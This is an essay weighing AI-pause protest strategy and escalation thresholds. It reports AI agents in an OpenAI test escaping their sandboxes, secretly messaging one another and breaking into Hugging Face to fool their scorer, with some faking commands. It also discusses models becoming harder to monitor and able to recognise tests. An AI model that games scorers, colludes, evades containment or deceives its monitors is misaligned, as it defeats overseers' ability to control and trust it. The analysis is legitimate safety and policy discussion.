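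The substitution argument therefore also applies to refusals at one company, but much less to a refusal that spans several. Staff could promise to stop working on fully automated RSI if enough of their counterparts at the other frontier companies promised the same, so nobody would have to go first. The July letter shows that employees of competing companies can act together. A joint refusal would be lawful and might well work, so anyone who says the movement has tried everything promising has to explain why it would fail. Outsiders can only urge employees to do it, as marchers in San Francisco did in September.

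Coxon's resignation shows what one employee can do alone. He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic, and he left before his Anthropic shares vested, according to AFP (2026). He still held shares in OpenAI and called them "blood money" in November, while admitting he was reluctant to give them up. After people mocked him for this, he promised to donate the proceeds to AI safety organisations. Most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, at least on paper, when Anthropic listed. Their wealth makes it easier for them to leave but also gives them a reason to want the company to do well.

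Employees also know things protesters can only guess at, such as when a training run starts and how a model behaved in tests. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose his shares as a result. After press reports about such agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. California's 2025 law protects some employees of frontier companies who report catastrophic risks. But staff can report only what they know, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got past their restrictions in July.

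If the employees most worried about the danger resign, those who remain are less worried on average, and fewer people are left to object in meetings. A worried employee may do more good by staying and refusing particular tasks. Staff lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of their work, so refusal is probably more effective now than it will be in a year.

### Gaining ground, or running out of time?

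Lawful politics has arguably gained ground since October 2025, when the movement had a new statement and a list of famous signatories. It now has a bill in Congress and a caucus that might amend a weaker bill, and chief executives say in public that development should slow. Voters have beaten the industry in dozens of towns. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although a pre-election poll in Wisconsin found that data centres mattered less to voters than the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

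On this view, a pause now depends on a small number of Republican senators and a president who hates the idea, and pictures of arrests would make both harder to persuade. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how legislators react to sit-ins.

People who think time is running out reply that none of these gains restricts a training run. The ballot measures concern buildings, the staff who signed the letter asked for preparations, and the summits produced a dialogue and an unwritten understanding about weapons. AI development is moving faster than any of these efforts. Coxon told AFP that AI could be very advanced and potentially very dangerous by the end of 2027, and he accuses Anthropic of wanting to begin RSI that year. If he is right, a federal law that has to wait for the next president would come at least a year too late.

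That is a strong argument against relying on an ordinary act of Congress, but a weaker one for blocking doors, because other lawful routes don't need Trump's signature. California could pass a stricter law, chief executives could promise to stop if their rivals do, and staff could refuse the work. Coxon himself says only political action will slow the companies.

On the evidence so far, activists haven't exhausted the promising lawful means and have barely tried some of them. The claim that those means will be too slow is harder to dismiss, but the next few months should help to test it. That claim would look weaker if the Miami summit produced a written commitment on frontier training, if a pause bill got a hearing and Republican sponsors by the summer of 2027, or if Trahan's audit rules became law. If cancelled data centres did not reappear elsewhere, that would suggest local votes limit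 computing power.

The claim that lawful means have been exhausted would look stronger if committees ignored the new bill, if Congress or the White House blocked state laws on AI, or if a company handed its research over to AI systems while legislators were still holding hearings. If spending on data centres kept growing, that would suggest the local victories had only moved the data centres elsewhere.

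If Congress held a proper, open debate on a pause and voted it down, the movement could fairly say that it had tried lawful means and failed. But its case would no longer meet Markovits's condition that the political system has kept the question from being considered.

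## What signs of danger would justify escalation?

Pause groups that still trust lawful means could decide now what would change their minds and state it as an escalation threshold, a condition under which they would move to more disruptive protest. No pause group appears to have published one. Elliot Callender came closest when he listed the conditions for ending his hunger strike.

### Why danger alone is not enough

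Evidence of danger is different from evidence that institutions are failing or that protest would work. AI agents that break out of a test are a sign of danger. A company that drops a safety promise, or a legislature that ignores a serious incident, is a sign that institutions are failing. Signs that protest would work are less dramatic. For example, a company might be about to make a decision it could still change, or its employees might say they would back the protesters.

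Signs of danger alone can't justify escalation. A higher probability of catastrophe makes a helpful protest more valuable and a harmful one more damaging. Protesters may also see signs of danger without knowing whether somebody is already dealing with it. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had been attacking its systems, and it began stopping the tests responsible the same day. Protesters who blocked its doors that afternoon would have had strong evidence of danger, but they would have obstructed the people shutting the agents down.

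Evidence that institutions are failing helps to meet the condition of last resort, but it doesn't show that a sit-in would help. If Congress blocked every state law on AI, the lawful routes would look less promising, but a blockade in San Francisco wouldn't look any more likely to work.

OpenAI's response to the July incident suggests what might indicate that protest would work. In late August, the company was delaying its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, until it had more evidence that its models would behave. Protesters could have tried to influence the decision about when to start that run by asking OpenAI to let outsiders check the evidence first, a demand the company could have granted.

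### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident is the clearest sign of danger so far. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in its own virtual computer, without internet access or contact with other agents. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it puts on its public products. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They found a way to leave each other messages, got on to the internet, and by 11 July were breaking into Hugging Face.

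*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had the answers to their tasks, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer was laxer than they thought, so the break-in gained them nothing.

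OpenAI's staff were the first people who could have noticed the agents' activity, and some did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May. A team inside the company saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it didn't know about the board, and they restarted the tests after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, about eight weeks after its team had seen the agents using the board. The company already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the software would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

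Outsiders then depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days on the company's premises. They mostly studied a single week, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems was outside their remit. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, though the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. There was too much material for three people to read, so they searched it with AI agents, including copies of one of the models involved. They were not confident they would have caught that model lying, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

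The incident could make AI look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI later found that one of its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Some agents refused to join in, and those that joined were trying to get a passing score, not power over people. The incident could also make AI look safer than it is. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to do one thing and did another. The fakes they found were small tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. The July incident was also not isolated. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause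 investigations*.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed after the investigation than before it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she compares the incident with the simple cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the agents followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt would, but lacked the ambition to take over and didn't treat humans as obstacles. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says the world should probably slow down now.

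### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Frontier companies promise in their safety policies to tighten safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. OpenAI, for example, thinks its Astra models may have "cyber-critical" capabilities, so it now monitors their reasoning whenever they use tools, not only during training and tests.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research matters most to people worried about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Before its listing, the company disclosed that it had passed such a threshold. Cotra compared Anthropic's policy with a report that her METR colleagues published on 5 November, and she also thought the company had already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration", as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

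After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but considers that figure very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

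Nobody outside Anthropic could have established this without the company's help. The speed-up had been under way for about a year when METR reported it, and anyone who looked only at released models would have seen a smaller one. Anthropic's previous published estimate was 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by including unreleased models. Readers also have to take much of the case on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to keep it from rival developers.

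Several things could make the acceleration look larger than it is. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In casual polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A company about to sell shares also stood to gain from seeming to have powerful AI. But METR saw no obstacle that would clearly stop the acceleration from continuing for another year, though it wasn't confident.

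Passing Anthropic's threshold shows that research is getting faster, not that a model would harm anyone. The next question is whether the company takes the precautions it promised, which is even harder to see from outside. In a letter to the British prime minister published on 30 November, the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, complained that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. The institute plans to propose voluntary standards within weeks.

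### Measurements anyone can read

METR also tests models that are already on sale. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best models can finish tasks that would take a person several days.

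These results have drawbacks as a trigger for protest, though they are attractive because anyone can read them. They arrive after a model's release, and companies often use their strongest models internally for months before that. They are also imprecise. In April 2026, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a group that had vowed to act when models reached 24 hours could not have known whether that threshold had been met.

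Judgment is another weak point. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing.

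OpenAI's own figures can be used to argue for or against escalation. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents humans as still central to the work. The company also thinks the law should require AI developers to report signs of recursive self-improvement. If that happened, protesters would no longer depend on what each company chose to publish.

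### Models that are harder to monitor

UK AISI tests new models before release, partly to find out how easily people could catch them misbehaving. Developers typically monitor a model by having another review its actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated when it warned of this in May, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

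Before a release, only the developer and a few testers with early access can see whether a model has become harder to monitor, so the public depends on what they publish. The finding could mislead people who take it as proof of bad intentions, because a model can become harder to monitor without trying to hide anything. It is better evidence that other information about the model has become less reliable. Safety tests would also be less reassuring if a model knew it was being tested, since it might behave more carefully than usual.

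### Will there be a warning shot?

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", meaning an AI incident serious enough to show the danger but not too serious to recover from. Many people who worry about AI have put their hopes in such an event because it might persuade the public without argument.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive the arrival of powerful AI. The science might prove too hard, humanity might ban the research, the systems might have goals that leave people unharmed, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous ones. A ban would be difficult because the whole world would have to agree to it while every country and company had a reason to carry on. Cappelen and colleagues therefore suggest that people who favour a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win one.

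They also point out that preventing small accidents through safety work may leave the public complacent and make a ban less likely. On their reasoning, it might be better to let some accidents happen.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to raise the chance of serious harm now for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed. They also doubt that doing so would work. If an AI system killed a few people, the companies could call it a technical fault and fix it. If one nearly destroyed humanity, it might be too late to act. An accident that prompted a ban would have to fall between the two, and there may not be one, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

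The moral objection is strongest against people who could have prevented an accident, such as engineers at an AI company. Pause groups don't run AI systems, so they can rarely prevent one. They only have to decide how to respond to an accident that others failed to prevent, and a group doesn't wrong the victims by asking for a law to protect other people.

The July incident partly answers the practical objections. It was a warning, and OpenAI, the company responsible, described it as one. Volunteers joined PauseAI faster, and a pause bill reached Congress two months later. But OpenAI also published a list of repairs, as Sterri and Skjelbred would have predicted, and no government has limited training because of the incident. Cotra doubts that there will be another warning as clear, because agents that wanted to hide from people could have hidden better than these did, and companies could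 make superficial fixes that hide the problem.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather mobilise people over lost jobs. A company can't dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. Trade unions already have members and links across borders, and small businesses might join them. A freeze that protected jobs would also protect against extinction, whatever its supporters thought about superintelligence. The plan only works if jobs disappear quickly, since workers may blame themselves if the losses are gradual. So they suggest that people worried about AI might have to support faster automation for a while, and oppose measures that soften its effects.

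The plan's proponents openly acknowledge that unemployed experts might misuse AI, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and tension between countries might make a treaty harder. The movement would also have to split into people who speed up automation and people who organise its victims, and the plan would fail if the public found out. That is a good reason to reject it, because few workers would trust a group that had helped to get them dismissed. Pause groups can still form alliances with workers who lose their jobs to AI, and support them, without wishing for those losses. In Social Change Lab's British trial, job losses moved people to act far more than extinction did.

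Some pause advocates object to waiting for a warning shot. They think the phrase gives people an excuse to put off the slow work of persuasion, and that an event serves as a warning only once people understand the danger it reveals. Someone who has never heard of the alignment problem may see the Hugging Face break-in as one more hacking story, and by the time investigators have explained it, most of the public has moved on. If these advocates are right, the movement should do the same work whether or not a warning comes, and has no need to hope for a disaster.

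This is a sound objection to doing nothing while waiting, but not to deciding in advance how to respond. Deciding in advance forces a group to say what an event would mean before it happens.

### How far should a sign change anyone's mind?

The size of a change of mind depends on how much more likely the sign is if the danger is real than if it isn't. That number is called the likelihood ratio. The calculation is simplest in odds:

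odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is giving odds of 1 to 9. A sign that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't changes the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. A sign sixteen times as likely changes them to 16 to 9, or 64%. The table also includes starting points of 0.12%, which the sceptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, and 50%.

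| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 0.12% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24% | 18% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.48% | 31% | 80% |
| 16 | 1.9% | 64% | 94% |

Even a very strong sign leaves the sceptic below 2%, so a group shouldn't expect an incident that alarms its members to alarm everyone.

People can also disagree about the ratio. A sceptic might say that agents tested without their usual safeguards would cheat in almost any world, including one where AI never threatened anybody, and give the July incident a ratio of 2. Christiano's reading would suggest a much higher one. Neither can prove the other wrong, but if both write down their numbers, they can at least see where they differ.

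If signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so four signs with a ratio of 2 are together as strong as one with a ratio of 16. METR's report on Anthropic, the newsletters about it and the forecasters who shortened their timelines after reading it all rely on the same data, so they should count as roughly one sign. People should also hardly change their minds over a sign they already expected. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complains that forecasters who were shocked by METR's report should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were saying much the same thing.

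Activists who would treat a sign as evidence of danger must also treat its absence as evidence against it. Suppose a group puts the chance of danger at 10%, and thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing a certain sign by next summer if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. The sign is 16 times as likely if the danger is real, so seeing it should raise the group's estimate to 64%. If it doesn't appear by then, the ratio is 20 to 95, and the estimate should fall to about 2.3%.

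The same arithmetic shows why it would matter if models could recognise tests. If 95% of safe models pass a safety test and only 30% of dangerous ones do, a pass lowers the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 3.4%. If dangerous models can recognise the test and 90% of them pass, the estimate falls only to about 9.5%. A pass would then be almost no evidence of safety, and public reassurance based on such tests should not make a group relax.

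### Writing a threshold in advance

A usable threshold specifies the sign of danger, the source the group will trust, how the group will respond, and when it will stand down. OpenAI adopted a short rule of this kind after July. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity after any of the most severe alerts about a model's behaviour, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule settles in advance who acts, how long they have, and what happens if they can't decide.

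A protest group could write something similar. Each example in the table pairs a sign of danger with a sign that an institution is failing.

| Sign | Source | Response | Stand down when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's AI agents break into outside systems, and after 30 days no independent investigator has seen the records | The company or the victim | A lawful rally, then a short, open sit-in | Investigators get access |
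| A company restarts training that it stopped for safety reasons, and gives no grounds | The company, or a named employee | A picket, and an appeal to staff to refuse the work | The company publishes its grounds |
| A company lets AI systems develop a successor without human approval, and no law forbids it | A government institute or an evaluator with access | Open sit-ins, if most other pause groups agree | The company restores human approval, or legislators fix a date for a vote |

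These responses are all nonviolent, and a group should state that no sign, however bad, would lead it to damage property or hurt anyone. Otherwise the public could see its list as a threat, and an unstable follower could take it as permission for violence. The demands are narrower than a pause, and a company could meet them within weeks, which gives protesters a way to succeed and a reason to stop.

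The events of July show how the rule about break-ins would work. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and the investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July. The group would have held its rally, if it wanted one, and cancelled the sit-in. That seems right, since the company had let outsiders in. But OpenAI set the limits of their visit, and members might have argued for weeks about whether six days and a narrow remit counted as access. The group would need to say beforehand how much access would be enough.

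The table leaves out whether a protest would work, because that depends on the circumstances at the time. Before acting, a group should ask whether the target can grant the demand, whether an earlier, milder protest got an answer, and whether sympathetic employees think a sit-in would help them. If the answers are mostly no, the group should look for another response, even if the threshold has been met. Thresholds are better if they permit escalation without committing a group to it.

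### Secrecy, shifting thresholds and false alarms

If a group publishes its threshold for escalation, the company knows how to avoid a sit-in, other pause groups can object in time, and members can't invent a justification in the heat of the moment. But a company could stay just short of the threshold. Prosecutors could also use the plan against a defendant who pleads necessity, because the judges in Wayne Hsiung's case treated careful preparation as evidence that there was no emergency. That legal risk matters less to a group that wants to persuade the public than to one that hopes for an acquittal.

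The companies' secrecy is the harder problem, because most signs of danger reach the public when a company discloses them or lets investigators in. If every disclosure led to a blockade, companies would have a reason to disclose less. Wijk and colleagues had a milder form of this worry, that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and they admit that it affected some of their decisions about the text. Protesters can reduce the problem by reacting more strongly to concealment than to bad news. For example, they might hold a rally if a company reports an incident within days and opens its records, but a sit-in if the incident comes out through a leak.

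Activists can also revise their thresholds, just as Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. Suppose a group had resolved to act when AI doubled the pace of research at a frontier company. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was "around twice", or 1.9 on the company's index, and could be as low as 1.3. Impatient members would say the company had crossed the line, and cautious ones would disagree. The group could have avoided this dispute by requiring the lower end of the range to be above two. It would also need a rule for changes in the measure, since METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks to the set behind its chart. The group could allow changes to its threshold only at fixed dates, and never in the weeks after an incident.

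The risk of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. If a group checks its signs once a month, with a 5% chance each time of wrongly deciding that one has appeared, it has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. If it also requires confirmation from an independent source with the same error rate, the chance falls to about 6%. But truly independent sources are rare, because METR and UK AISI both rely partly on what the companies give them.

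OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows many false alarms because pausing a test for an hour does little harm. But a small movement could lose the trust of the officials it most needs if it holds a sit-in over an incident that turns out to be an ordinary software fault. So protesters should, by default, wait until somebody confirms a sign of danger before breaking the law. They can write to legislators or call a rally before then.

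If Cotra is right that the next rogue agents may cover their tracks, a group that waits for confirmation of danger might never get it. The group could therefore count the loss of oversight as a sign of danger in itself. If UK AISI lost its early access to new models, or said it could no longer tell whether they were behaving, the group would have a reason to act that didn't depend on catching a model misbehaving. It would demand that the access be restored, which a government could enforce.
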